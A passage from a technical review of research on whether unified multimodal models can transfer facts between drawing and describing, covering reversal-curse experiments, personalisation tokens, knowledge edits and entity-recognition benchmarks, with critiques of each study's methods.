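This is a strict reversal in form, but the model had already learned what a rice cooker looks like. When it is asked to draw one, that earlier appearance competes with the relabelled microwave, whereas the name Welson has no competing face. The pairs that taught the models new information are a better comparison, and for those the study found some limited influence in both directions.

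Even that small influence is hard to interpret. For those pairs, the researchers scored drawings by their CLIP similarity to a reference image. This score can rise because the model has picked up the general style of the training images. Training another model on unrelated pairs in the same style would show how much of the gain came from learning the right object.

### Drawing first and then describing

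A model that can draw Welson and describe pictures should be able to describe her by first drawing her and then describing the drawing. Aerni and colleagues suggest that modal aphasia may persist until models can do this as part of their reasoning.

They tried a crude version on ChatGPT-5 by telling it to "first visualize" each poster and then describe it. The descriptions still had far more errors than the pictures and contained all the major invented details. But ChatGPT-5 couldn't generate images while reasoning, so it had no picture to look at. The experiment shows only that asking a model to imagine a poster isn't enough to correct its descriptions.

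Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, tested the idea with real pictures. They invented 350 facts, 50 in each of seven categories, and taught them to BAGEL, GLM-Omni and SenseNova-U1 through images alone. For example, to teach a footballer's shirt number, they used an image of the numbered shirt and a prompt that named the player but not the number. Each fact had about 25 such images. They also trained the models on 10,000 unrelated text questions so that an unfamiliar answer format wouldn't hold them back, which reduces one of the worries about Harmon.

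Before trying any remedy, Li and colleagues found much the same gap as Aerni and colleagues. SenseNova-U1 drew 88% of the shirt numbers correctly but gave none of them in words. Its average text score was 20%, slightly above the 16% expected from guessing, while the other two models scored below that. Li and colleagues describe this as partial transfer from images to language. The evidence is weak, because nearly two thirds of SenseNova-U1's advantage over guessing came from questions about which of two countries on an invented map is larger.

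For half of the invented entities, they then added training examples in which the model answers a question about the entity in words. For the other half, the facts still appeared only in images. This resembles the design of Coda-Forno and colleagues' text experiments, except that here the name was always the input.

A second version of the extra training combined drawing and answering. In each added example, the model begins its response, draws a picture of the entity, reads the relevant detail from it and then answers. The table shows average scores. The first two rows cover all 350 facts, and the rest cover the 175 facts that appeared only in images.

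| | BAGEL | GLM-Omni | SenseNova-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing, no extra training | 31.4% | 54.0% | 61.1% |
| Text answer, no extra training | 8.9% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| Text answer, after text examples | 15.4% | 12.6% | 28.0% |
| Text answer, after combined examples | 17.1% | 26.9% | 28.6% |
| Drawing first, after combined examples | 20.6% | 41.1% | 34.9% |

The two middle rows show that a unified model can sometimes put into words what it learned only by drawing, which matters for the claim by Aerni and colleagues that modal aphasia is a fundamental property of current unified models. Practice at answering questions about some entities helped the models describe others that they had only drawn. On badge shapes, where guessing gives 20%, SenseNova-U1 reached 68% after the text examples and 84% after the combined ones.

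But after the text examples, all three models still scored zero on shirt numbers and book titles that they had learned only from images, although they had learned to answer many of the same questions about the other entities. There were only five possible badge shapes, but there were a hundred shirt numbers, and every book had its own title. An invented person's name is more like a book title than a badge shape, so it is unlikely to transfer easily.

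The combined examples worked less well without practice at drawing. In another run with GLM-Omni, the researchers kept the examples unchanged but stopped scoring the model on the pictures in them, and its average text score fell from 26.9% to 13.7%. The test allowed no drawing in either case, so learning to produce the picture in the middle of an answer seems to have made the same facts easier to recall in words.

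Li and colleagues also found that the models were usually more likely to give a fact in words if they could draw it. After the text examples, SenseNova-U1 answered correctly for 46% of the facts it drew correctly and 5% of those it didn't. However, this comparison pools all seven categories. If some categories are easier in both forms, that alone could produce the pattern, even if drawing a particular fact didn't help the model say it.

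Letting the models draw before they answered improved the averages again, as the last row of the table shows. The gain was clearest for shirt numbers, which no model got right without drawing. After drawing, BAGEL got 4% right, GLM-Omni 36% and SenseNova-U1 20%. In one example, SenseNova-U1 at first said that a player called Dulmark wears number 69. When it drew the shirt before answering, the picture showed the correct number, 31, and the model read its answer from the picture.

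On the 175 test questions, drawing first gave GLM-Omni 25 more right answers, SenseNova-U1 11 more and BAGEL 6 more, though BAGEL got worse at counts and sizes. None of the models could give a single book title, even after drawing the book. This is surprising for SenseNova-U1, which had drawn 78% of the titles correctly before the extra training. It may have drawn the books less well in the middle of an answer, or misread its own pictures.

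The method's accuracy depends on both steps. If a model draws Welson's eyes in the right colour 80% of the time and reads eye colour off a picture correctly 90% of the time, it would answer correctly about 72% of the time, plus the few cases where a misreading happens to correct a wrong drawing. Li and colleagues used the method only on models already trained to combine the steps. A simpler test, requiring no further training, would be to have Janus-Pro draw Welson, give it the finished portrait as a new input and ask about her eyes. This would show whether the model needs anything more than a chance to look at its own drawing.

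Drawing first doesn't solve the reversed question, because drawing starts from a name. A model asked to identify Welson from her portrait has no name to draw from unless someone supplies a list of candidates.

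## Facts learned as text, asked for as pictures

A model can also learn from text alone what someone looks like and then be asked to draw them. This doesn't test reversal by itself, but in one such experiment the researchers also asked the questions backwards and concluded that the reversal curse persists in image generation.

### Ten characters who exist only in text

Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, created profiles of ten invented characters, each with a gender, age group, hair colour, skin colour, favourite fruit and favourite flower. Kaelorix, for example, is a blond white boy who likes strawberries and sunflowers. Some names suggest the wrong gender (Aurelius is a girl and Thalassia a boy), so a model that guessed from the name would often be wrong.

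The researchers fine-tuned four unified models on 40 text-only questions and answers per character. BAGEL went through the data 60 times and the other models 30 times. The researchers counted a training run as successful only if the model could then answer every text question about the character's attributes. If a model from a successful run later failed to draw Kaelorix's favourite fruit, it had still learned the fact in text.

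In the forward task, the model had to draw a character, or the character's favourite fruit or flower, from the character's name. In the inverse task, it had to draw the character from a description of the character's attributes. The description presumably gave the favourite fruit or flower, since the hair colour and age would have revealed what to draw. For the forward task, Niu and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each character. For the inverse task, they trained each copy on two characters, so that it had to identify which one the prompt described.

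Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrote a caption for each picture and then compared the caption with the correct answer without using the picture again. A portrait counted as correct only if the skin colour, hair colour, age group and gender all matched. For a fruit or flower, only the type had to match.

| | Forward | Inverse | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blip3o | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
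| Janus-Pro | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| BAGEL | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| BAGEL with written reasoning | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

The overall scores imply about three forward pictures for every two inverse ones. The smallest counts that fit are 30 forward pictures (three per character) and 20 inverse ones. If those are the real counts, Janus-Pro got one picture right in each direction, and Blip3o beat BAGEL on the forward task by three pictures.

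### Writing the answer down before drawing it

BAGEL can write out its reasoning before it draws. Doing so raised its forward score from about 3 of 30 pictures to 19 of 30, but raised its inverse score only from 0 of 20 to 3 of 20.

The forward gain arises because BAGEL, when asked to draw Kaelorix's favourite fruit, can first write that it is strawberries, as its training taught it to, and then draw strawberries, which it could already do. Li and colleagues similarly found that models recalled facts learned from pictures better in words if they drew first. In both cases, the model recalls the fact in the form in which it learned it and then converts it.

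For the inverse task, BAGEL would have to write "Kaelorix" after reading about strawberries. If all 40 training questions gave the name and asked for an attribute, BAGEL was never trained to predict the name after an attribute. The same language model writes the reasoning, so the reversal curse affects that too.

BAGEL might get around this by listing the two characters it has learned about, recalling each one's favourite fruit and picking the character that matches. Every step would then run in the trained direction, as when a text-to-image model chooses a name by scoring each candidate. But BAGEL would first have to produce the two names. Putting both in the prompt would be an easy way to test whether that is the obstacle.

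Niu and colleagues also tested BAGEL on tasks that didn't need stored facts. In one prompt, @ represented apples and * represented bananas, and BAGEL had to draw the fruit represented by @. The prompts came in pairs with the same rules but different target objects, and BAGEL had to get both right. It failed on all 100 one-step pairs without reasoning, but with reasoning it succeeded on 75% of them and on 46% of pairs with three-step rules. On arithmetic prompts, such as drawing as many erasers as 3 − 2, reasoning raised its score from 7% to 60%.

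These results suggest that BAGEL's low forward score on the characters comes only partly from trouble retrieving knowledge stored on the language side. BAGEL often can't draw the result of a simple inference even when the prompt contains everything it needs. The grading makes the symbol task look somewhat harder than it is, though, because a picture of the right fruit beside an @ would count as wrong.

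The researchers then tried to train BAGEL to work without written reasoning. They had it draw pictures with reasoning, kept those that BAGEL judged correct, and fine-tuned it on the prompts and pictures with the reasoning removed. On one-step symbol rules, its success rate without reasoning rose from 0% to 69%. Training directly on longer rules failed, apparently because BAGEL learned to always draw the same one of the two objects. Training on short rules before longer ones worked better, with success rates of 64%, 46% and 27% for one, two and three steps.

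Applied to Kaelorix, this method would train BAGEL to produce pictures of strawberries in response to his name. That might fix the forward task, but only by supplying the text-to-image examples that the experiment had left out. It would help less with the inverse task, because reasoning produces few correct pictures to train on there.

### Editing a fact in text

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, tested the forward direction on a much larger scale. They made 2,971 changes to the facts three unified models had learned, for instance changing the color of apples to blue. They used existing editing methods that directly alter weights in the middle layers of the language component, rather than training on questions and answers. They then prompted the models for pictures without revealing the new fact, and used a large vision-language model to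 check whether the pictures showed it.

The table gives the results for PMET, one of the three editing methods they tried.

| | New fact in text answer | Correct picture, drawn directly | New fact in written reasoning | Correct picture after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2% | 9.7% | 53.6% | 28.3% |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76.3% | 18.5% | 53.2% | 19.3% |
| OmniGen2 | 76.2% | 11.4% | 52.0% | 16.0% |

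The first column is a generous measure because it checks only the first token of the answer, and the prompt is the same sentence the researchers used for the edit. Part of the drop from text to pictures therefore comes from the change to unfamiliar wording. The third column is a better baseline because the model has to recall the new fact from a different prompt. Even against that baseline, Ovis-U1 drew the fact correctly only about half as often as it stated it, and the other two models did so about a third as often.

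Written reasoning helped with every combination of model and editing method, by as much as 18.6 percentage points. A remaining failure doesn't necessarily mean that image generation had no access to the fact. As with the relabelled rice cooker, what the model had already learned about how apples look competes with the new fact. Some facts are also hard to show in a picture. Occupations were the easiest relations to draw, probably because uniforms and tools identify them, while the creator of a work was among the hardest, since authorship is rarely visible. Gao and colleagues didn't include an inverse task.

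### What Blip3o's query tokens contain

Among the models tested without written reasoning, Blip3o did best in both studies, though Niu and colleagues' comparison depends on only a few pictures. In Gao and colleagues' study, it also gained the least from reasoning. Its design may explain both results. Blip3o adds a fixed set of learned query tokens after the prompt, and the image generator works from the information these tokens collect.

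Niu and colleagues decoded the model's internal state at each query token into word probabilities. When the prompt asked for Kaelorix's favourite fruit, words describing him, such as "kid" and "male", became prominent in the middle queries. Words such as "strawberries" and "berry" emerged in the later queries and peaked at the last one. The researchers interpret this as a hidden version of written reasoning, in which the model first identifies the character and then the fruit.

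The order of the words fits that interpretation, but the decoding doesn't show that the earlier words lead to the later ones. Blip3o doesn't need to identify Kaelorix as a boy to retrieve what he eats, so "kid" and "male" could be by-products of processing his name. A better test would be to alter the middle queries and check whether the strawberries disappear.

Gao and colleagues measured how much editing and reasoning change the signal that reaches the image generator. For two signals $a$ and $b$, they used the distance

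$$1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

which is zero when the signals point in the same direction. On a sample of 100 edits, editing alone moved the signal by 0.031 in BLIP3o-4B and by 0.018 in the other two models. With written reasoning added, the distance from the unedited model grew to 0.064 in BLIP3o-4B, 0.092 in OmniGen2 and 0.154 in Ovis-U1. Gao and colleagues suggest that BLIP3o-4B changes least because it has to compress the reasoning into a fixed number of query tokens, whereas Ovis-U1 passes the full text to its image generator.

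So the query tokens may retrieve some facts without help but limit what written reasoning can add. The distances alone can't establish this, because adding almost any text to a prompt changes the signal. Comparing the result with that of an unrelated passage of the same length would show how much of the change comes from the recalled fact.

### How far the comparison with the reversal curse holds

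Niu and colleagues compare the lower inverse scores to the reversal curse that Berglund and colleagues found in text. The evidence is weak for the models without written reasoning. Two of the ten characters like apples and two like roses, so a model that always drew an apple for a fruit and a rose for a flower would get 4 of the 30 forward pictures right. That equals Qwen-Image's score and is higher than BAGEL's and Janus-Pro's. The study has no zero-exposure control, which would show what the models draw without having seen the facts.

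Janus-Pro had a slightly higher success rate on the inverse task, but it got only one picture right in each direction, which is too little evidence to mean much. Together, the four models got roughly 14 of 120 forward pictures and 3 of 80 inverse pictures right. This may indicate a difference, but all the pictures depend on the same ten characters.

BAGEL's scores of 19 out of 30 forward and 3 out of 20 inverse with reasoning are too far apart to be explained by chance, but the inverse task was harder. Every inverse picture had to be a portrait with four correct attributes, whereas probably two thirds of the forward pictures showed a fruit or flower and needed only one correct attribute. All 19 forward successes could have been fruit and flowers. A fairer comparison would use only portraits, asking for Kaelorix by name in one direction and for the character whose favourite fruit is strawberries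 in the other.

The inverse task also requires an extra step, because the model has to get from strawberries to Kaelorix and then from Kaelorix to his appearance. Each copy of the model had learned about only two characters, so a copy that picked one at random and drew it correctly would score 50%. BAGEL scored only 15%, so picking the wrong character can't be the whole problem. It must often have failed to recall a character's appearance or to draw it correctly.

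This experiment can show at most that an ordinary reversal failure in text also affects the pictures a model draws. The reversed step, from strawberries to Kaelorix, goes from text to text, and in both tasks the model then produces the picture from text. Even a clean result therefore wouldn't show that a link between a name and an image fails to reverse. One check is to ask the model in words whose favourite fruit is strawberries. If it can't answer, that is enough to explain why it fails to draw Kaelorix.

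A strict reversal wasn't possible with these characters because the training included no pictures. Showing the model a blond white boy and asking for his name would test whether it can apply a written description to a picture, but the description would fit millions of boys. Naming people from photographs becomes a reasonable test when the descriptions are more detailed.

### Names learned from photographs or from descriptions

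In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave 100 invented people unique names and detailed appearances. An image generator, Imagen 3, made photographs of each person, and Gemini 2.0 described them as if talking about a friend. Each person had 100 photographs and 100 descriptions for training, plus one of each for testing.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4b, a vision-language model, to name a person from either a photograph or a description, then tested it on new photographs and new descriptions. The ranges below cover three training runs, each of which also taught the model the people's favourite numbers in a different way.

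| Trained to name people from | Name from a new description | Name from a new photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 100% | 35–36% |
| Photographs | 62–68% | 100% |

Random guessing among the 100 names would be right 1% of the time, so a lot of the learning carried over. Wen and colleagues describe the transfer as stronger from image to text than from text to image, where the direction refers to the kind of input the model learned from. Gemma always output a name in these tests and did not generate any images.

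That probably explains why the scores are so much higher than those for reversed facts in text. Training had already taught Gemma to produce each name, and the test changed only the clue. Gemma could also connect a picture of pink hair with the words "pink hair", so a photograph could partly replace a description. The prediction-target account allows for this transfer.

The clues may also have been easier to recognise than faces, because each person's profile included clothes, an accessory, a facial expression and a background. Gemma could have recognised someone partly by a pink shirt and a view of mountains. It is less clear why training on photographs transferred better than training on descriptions. A model trained on photographs could rely on details of a face that no description mentions, which should make it worse at recognising people from descriptions. Perhaps the models trained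 on descriptions relied too much on the wording.

Wen and colleagues tried several ways to narrow the gap:

- Varied examples. When Gemma saw the same photograph of each person over and over, its accuracy started to fall after 25 passes. A new photograph or description on each pass prevented this and raised accuracy on both kinds of input, but didn't improve transfer relative to accuracy on the trained kind.
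- Larger models. The versions with 12 and 27 billion parameters were more accurate on both kinds of input, with a similar rate of transfer.
- Hints in the prompt. Telling Gemma to recall what it had learned "from another domain" made no significant difference.
- Captioning practice. Training Gemma to describe additional pictures from the same invented dataset clearly improved transfer in both directions. Captioned photographs from COCO didn't help.

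The captioning result suggests that the weak point was the step between appearance and words, since the captioning examples gave no extra practice in producing names. Writing things down helped BAGEL, but the hints only told Gemma to remember. A model trained on descriptions could first describe a new photograph and then name the person from its own description. If it described people well, its score should rise from 35% towards the 100% it gets with Gemini's descriptions.

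Wen and colleagues also found signs that Gemma had partly separate routes to the same name. They tried to make it forget the names by training it further with the wrong names for the people. When a model that had learned from photographs was then trained on descriptions with the wrong names, it got much worse at naming people from descriptions but hardly any worse at naming them from photographs. If both kinds of input used a single stored link between person and name, changing that link should have affected both.

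Only the favourite-number test used the name as the input. In one run, Gemma learned to give both the name and the number from a photograph. When the researchers then gave it only the name, it produced the right number 7% of the time. This required going from the name back to the person, the reverse of what it had learned. In another run, Gemma learned to give the name from a photograph and the number from the name. It then gave the right number from a photograph 65% of the time, so joining two steps worked much better when both ran in the trained direction.

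This comes closer to a reversed link between name and image than anything in Niu and colleagues' experiment, but it isn't clear evidence of one. The equivalent scores for descriptions were 8% and 11%, so Gemma did badly there even when it didn't have to reverse either step. It might therefore have failed with the names because it couldn't combine two facts. Asking Gemma to pick the named person from several new photographs would remove the favourite number from the test, although Gemma could still succeed by naming each photograph in turn.

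## Teaching a model one new person or object

Personalisation means teaching an already trained model a new name from a few photographs. The owner of a Shiba Inu called Bo might supply four pictures, then ask the model whether Bo is in another photograph, or ask it to draw him in a firefighter's outfit. Because the model has never encountered this Bo, personalisation seems a good way to test whether a link between a name and a picture, learned in one direction, also works in the other. Most personalisation experiments don't test this, but one recent study of invented names comes close to a strict reversal test in both directions.

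### One new name, two losses

Many methods represent the new name with trainable tokens. *Yo'Chameleon* (Nguyen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts each prompt with a sentence of the form "[name] is [sixteen learned tokens]". Each token is a vector with no spelling, which training adjusts while almost everything else in the model stays frozen. A set of such vectors is called a soft prompt.

Textual inversion and DreamBooth personalise text-to-image models. *MM-R1* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as fine-tuning either token vectors or the model's weights for each subject. Textual inversion changes the vectors, and DreamBooth changes the weights. Both use a denoising loss, with the name in the prompt and the photograph as the target.

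Yo'LLaVA and MyVLM personalise vision-language models. Their loss is computed on written answers, so the learned vectors only have to make the right words more probable. Yo'LLaVA's training data contains two kinds of questions. The first is whether the subject is in a given photograph, with pictures of both the subject and other things. The second is simple questions about the subject, such as what type of object it is. Nguyen and colleagues reuse this format.

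In most of the experiments below, "recognition" means answering a yes-or-no question about a picture. The question already contains the name, so the task runs neither from name to picture nor from picture to name. A model can therefore become very good at recognising Bo without ever learning to write "Bo" when shown his picture.

### Using one task's tokens for the other

Nguyen and colleagues personalised Chameleon, a unified model that represents text and pictures as tokens in one sequence. For ten people's faces, they trained sixteen tokens on one task, either recognising the person or drawing them, and tested the tokens on both. The recognition score gives equal weight to photographs with and without the subject, so always answering "no" would score 0.5. CLIP similarity compares the drawings with real photographs of the subject, and face similarity does the same with a face-recognition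 model. The untrained scores in the first row are for 40 subjects, including these ten people.

| Tokens trained on | Recognition | CLIP similarity | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.425 | 0.009 |
| Questions and answers only | 0.784 | 0.120 | 0.032 |
| Images only | 0.108 | 0.742 | 0.225 |
| Both, 16 shared tokens | 0.564 | 0.687 | 0.193 |
| Both, 32 shared tokens | 0.562 | 0.684 | 0.194 |
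| Both, 16 tokens for each task | 0.747 | 0.761 | 0.224 |

The scores are too low to be explained by a reversal failure alone, though the result looks like a perfect one. A model that had only failed to learn the other direction should score about the same as the untrained model. Tokens trained on images brought recognition far below 0.5, probably because they stopped Chameleon from giving a usable yes or no. Tokens trained on questions brought CLIP similarity below the 0.3 to 0.5 that the supplement to *Yo'Chameleon* lists for random output. Each set of tokens seems to have disrupted the other task, which would hide any link that had carried over.

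The last three rows concern interference between the tasks. Doubling the number of shared tokens made no difference, so separate tokens don't do better just because they add capacity. Simply joining two separately trained sets also failed, scoring 0.502 for recognition and 0.156 for faces. In the successful version, the model had to write out the set of tokens for the current task before it answered or drew.

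### Shared or separate tokens

An, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *UniCTokens* that separate tokens lose useful information. They personalised Show-o for 20 subjects (ten people, five pets and five objects) in three stages. The first trains 16 shared tokens on questions and answers, the second adds tokens for drawing, and the third adds tokens for fine detail to improve recognition.

After the first stage, Show-o had learned about the subjects only through questions. Its images of people had a face similarity of 0.060, little better than the 0.048 it got from a written description of each person. So there was almost no sign that it had learned to generate images of these people through the shared tokens.

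After the second stage, the score rose to 0.349, compared with 0.210 when the researchers skipped the first stage. An and colleagues take this as evidence that understanding improves generation. But the version that skipped the first stage also had 20 fewer passes of training, and both versions learned in both directions because the second stage includes questions and answers as well as pictures. The gain may therefore come from more training or a better order. Training on everything at once gave 0.288, against 0.334 for all three stages, which suggests that order matters somewhat.

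The third stage raised recognition from 0.621 to 0.790, while extra training alone raised it to 0.670. The rest of the gain depended on initializing the new tokens from parts of the picture that An and colleagues identified by watching how Show-o drew the subject step by step. Drawing helped recognition here, but a separate program transferred the information, so the result doesn't show that the link from name to picture also works in reverse.

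In *Unified Personalized Understanding, Generating and Editing*, Zhong, Lin and colleagues (2026) favour separate tokens for understanding and generation. Their method, OmniPersona, personalises BAGEL with 16 tokens for each, and a different part of the network processes each set. Without this separation, recognition fell from 0.852 to 0.804, while face similarity barely changed (0.413 to 0.402). Adding image-editing examples, such as removing the subject from a photograph, improved recognition by about one point. Every version was trained on both understanding and generation, so these results don't show whether training on one alone transfers to the other.

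### The red hat

An and colleagues also tested whether a model can draw a fact about a subject that it learned only from text. For example, the training questions included the fact that Bo has a red hat, but no picture showed the hat. They then prompted the model to draw Bo wearing "its hat", and a vision-language model scored from 0 to 1 how well the picture matched the fact.

UniCTokens scored 0.359 and Yo'Chameleon 0.266. Textual inversion and DreamBooth learned only from pictures, so their score of 0.07 is a rough floor. Show-o scored 0.770 with a written description in the prompt, so it could draw most of the required things from a description.

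OmniPersona scored 0.613 when it turned the request into a question ("What is Bo's hat like?"), answered it in words and rewrote the prompt with the answer. Without these steps it scored 0.312. Writing the fact down first also helped BAGEL draw Kaelorix's strawberries. Both tests measure transfer from text to pictures, not reversal. The OmniPersona test is also small, with one or two such facts for each of the 20 subjects.

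### Looking similar is not enough

An image can score well on CLIP similarity by showing roughly the right kind of thing. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o worked from written descriptions and scored 0.636 for CLIP similarity but only 0.028 for faces. Its pictures apparently matched the descriptions without looking like the particular people.

The two measures can rank methods in opposite orders. In An and colleagues' results, UniCTokens scored higher than DreamBooth on CLIP similarity (0.750 to 0.649) but lower on faces (0.334 to 0.436). This may be partly because the CLIP score covers all the subjects and the face score covers only the people.

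Face-recognition systems typically accept two pictures as the same person when their similarity is at least 0.4 to 0.5. By that standard, Yo'Chameleon's 0.224 isn't a recognisable likeness. Soft prompts reached 0.427 in a small trial with at least 300 photographs per subject. A low score after training on four photographs may therefore just mean that four weren't enough, even in the trained direction.

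### Invented names in both directions

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) came much closer to a strict reversal test in *Where a New Concept Must Enter*. They gave invented names to 56 three-dimensional models of objects, after checking that BAGEL didn't already associate the names with anything. They rendered each object from 60 viewpoints for training and 20 others for testing. They trained one version of BAGEL only to draw the objects from captions containing their names, and another only to write the captions from the pictures. Both versions trained for 480 steps using small added weight matrices.

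The researchers tested names in two ways. In the matching test, BAGEL was given a picture and four names and chose one. In the production test, the prompt contained the picture but no names. The researchers measured the probability BAGEL assigned to each of eight names as the next words, corrected for how common each name was in general, and checked whether the right one ranked highest. To test BAGEL's drawings, they checked whether an image-recognition model could pick out the intended object from 24 candidates.

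| | Matching the name | Producing the name | Drawing the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained BAGEL | 24.3% | 14.1% | 3.9% |
| Trained only to draw | 52.0% | 14.1% | 65.3% |
| Trained only to caption | 98.9% | 93.8% | 36.0% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 12.5% | 4.2% |

The model that had learned to draw the objects did no better than the untrained model at producing their names, as one would expect from the reversal curse. The test is sensitive, because it would count the right name if BAGEL ranked it first among the eight, even if BAGEL would never have written it unprompted. Berglund and colleagues similarly found that the right name was no more probable than a random one.

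The same model could still match names to pictures about half the time. With the names in the prompt, it could start from each name, as it did in training, and compare the result with the picture. When the researchers shuffled the names, its accuracy fell to the untrained level, so the model had learned which name went with which object.

The production scores are all multiples of 1/64, so they probably come from only 64 pictures, perhaps eight each of eight objects. The difference between 9 and 60 correct answers is far too large to be chance, but a test this small could easily miss transfer of a few percentage points.

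### Why captioning helped with drawing

In the other direction, and more surprisingly, a model trained only to write captions drew the right object from its name 36% of the time. Qiu and colleagues measure the share of the possible gain that transfers from one task to the other. Their formula is similar to the one given earlier, but its upper reference point is a model trained directly on the tested task. They get 54% from captioning to drawing and 36% from drawing to matching, a difference that could be due to chance.

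A strict version of the prediction-target account doesn't allow for the 54%. BAGEL may have reached it by learning what kind of thing each name refers to. If it learned that an invented word means a sort of kettle, it could draw an ordinary kettle, which might be enough to identify the right object when no other candidate is a kettle. Drawing an ordinary person wouldn't identify Halsey Welson among 23 other portraits.

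Captioning could also teach part of the direction from name to appearance, because a model writes each word of a caption with the earlier words as context. If the caption names the object and then describes it, BAGEL practices going from the name to a description, and it can already draw from descriptions. Ending every caption at the name would prevent this practice.

Qiu and colleagues give a different explanation, based on which weights learn the link. BAGEL has one set of weights that both tasks use and another that only drawing uses. When the researchers trained only the shared attention weights, BAGEL matched names correctly 98.4% of the time but drew the right object only 7.8% of the time. When they trained only the shared feed-forward weights, the figures were 99.1% and 33.9%. They conclude that attention learned a shortcut from the picture to the name, while the feed-forward layers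 stored something that drawing could use.

They also added links at chosen layers of the model. With all weights frozen, editing the name's internal state at layer 7 of 28 gave about 80% of the improvement in drawing that training gave. The same kind of edit from layer 14 onwards had no effect. In another version, they trained the name's state at layer 14 to resemble BAGEL's encoding of the object's picture, without using a drawing loss. This model drew the right object 80.8% of the time, more often than the model trained to draw. It lost only 0.1% of its general drawing ability, compared with 41% for ordinary training, but its accuracy at producing the names was still at chance.

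That last result makes sense if the name, as input, now affects BAGEL somewhat as a picture of the object does. BAGEL could then generate images from the name and compare the name with a picture, but it would not have learned to write the name.

This also helps explain the soft-prompt results. When Qiu and colleagues put the link only into the name's input vector, as a soft prompt does, transfer was no better than with no training. Edits at a suitable depth worked only in models that read pictures with an encoder trained to capture meaning, not in those using codes designed to reconstruct the image. Chameleon uses reconstruction codes, so its failure to transfer may come from those codes and from soft prompts, and is weak evidence about whether direction matters in other models. However, the comparison covers only four models, which differ in many other ways.

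Qiu and colleagues chose their comparisons using one group of eight objects and then repeated them on the other six groups. The four comparisons most important to their argument replicated in all six, but most effects were smaller than in the first group, by a factor of up to 2.4. The researchers withdrew two other findings that didn't replicate.

### What a test with people would add

BAGEL was trained on all of these objects in one direction, so it never saw other new names that worked both ways. Wang and Sun argue that a model needs such examples before it can reverse a link. A stronger test could use the 600 synthetic portraits that include Welson's. One model would learn both to name and to draw most of the people. Of the rest, it would learn just to draw some and just to name others. The remaining people would serve as a control, with their names and faces never appearing together in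 training. Training captions would end at the name. At test time, the model would have to write the name without seeing any candidates, and its drawings would have to be recognisable among people of similar age, sex and hairstyle. Researchers would also score the trained direction.

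## Well-known entities in released models

Researchers can teach BAGEL an invented name in one direction and test it in the other. They can't do this with the Eiffel Tower, because its name and picture are presumably already in every released model's training data, in unknown proportions. Tests on well-known entities can still locate a failure, for instance by distinguishing a model that doesn't recognise a picture from one that recognises it but lacks a fact, but they can't establish which direction the training left out.

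### Failing to recognise or failing to recall

Benchmarks often test naming only indirectly, through factual questions about a pictured entity. To answer "When was this tower built?", a model has to recognise the tower and then recall the date.

*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines which step goes wrong in four models that reason in writing before they answer: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. The models answered the 1,257 test questions of ViQuAE, a benchmark whose questions refer to an entity only through its picture. GPT-6 Luna then judged each wrong answer and its reasoning. In 76.3% of the wrong answers, on average, the model had mistaken the pictured entity for a different one. When the researchers replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models got 84.9% of those questions right.

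The 84.9% therefore applies only to cases of mistaken identity, and the corrected cases make up about 65% of all wrong answers (0.763 × 0.849). The name may not account for all of these corrections, because these models sample their answers and a second try with the same picture would probably have corrected some of them.

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, seem to find the opposite. They tested Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings (from the PopVQA dataset) and about plants and animals (from iNaturalist). They checked whether the model recognised the entity. If it did but answered the question wrongly, they asked again and included the entity's name. The table shows the range across the four models, as a share of all questions.

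| | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Entity not recognised | 9–23% | 6–26% |
| Recognised, wrong answer, right once named | 14–21% | 13–21% |
| Recognised, wrong answer even when named | 37–38% | 51–64% |

Here missing facts are a much bigger problem than missing recognition, but the recognition check was easy. The model had to say yes to the right name and no to three others the researchers picked at random from the same broad group, such as mammals. A model that can tell a bat from a beaver could accept the right bat's name and reject the other three without knowing the species. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass the check for an entity it represents too coarsely to answer the question.

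Models did much worse when asked for the name outright. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, which introduced PopVQA, a dataset of 15,395 pictured entities. LLaVA-1.5-7B named 925 of them (6%) and Qwen2-VL named 3,143 (20%). The models in Vo and colleagues' study are newer and were tested on a filtered sample, but that probably doesn't explain all of the difference between 20% and at least 77%. Similarly, after BAGEL learned to draw objects with invented names, it could match the names to pictures about half the time but couldn't produce the names.

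The questions differed too. Vo and colleagues removed any question that one of their models could answer when shown a blank white picture, which probably left harder facts. The two studies are therefore compatible, but only Min and colleagues' result is about whether a model can come up with the right identity unaided.

### Names that come and go

Min and colleagues also asked directly for the names of the entities in the same ViQuAE pictures. Qwen3.5-9B correctly named 41.6% of the entities but answered 55.9% of the factual questions. A correct factual answer doesn't prove that the model could name the entity, because the wording of a question can narrow down the answer and partial recognition is sometimes enough. For example, a model that can tell that a building is in Venice can give its country without knowing which building it is. The grading also counted a name as wrong if it was less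 specific than the reference.

A wrong name doesn't prove that the model lacks the link, either. For many pictures, the models gave the right name in some attempts and a wrong one in others. Min and colleagues took pictures that a model had named correctly in one to seven of eight attempts. They cut off the model's reasoning just before its first wrong guess, inserted text and let the model continue. Compared with inserting nothing, an extra general description of the picture raised accuracy by 2.1 points, while a distinctive detail, such as the keys that traditionally identify Saint Peter, raised it by 13.3 points.

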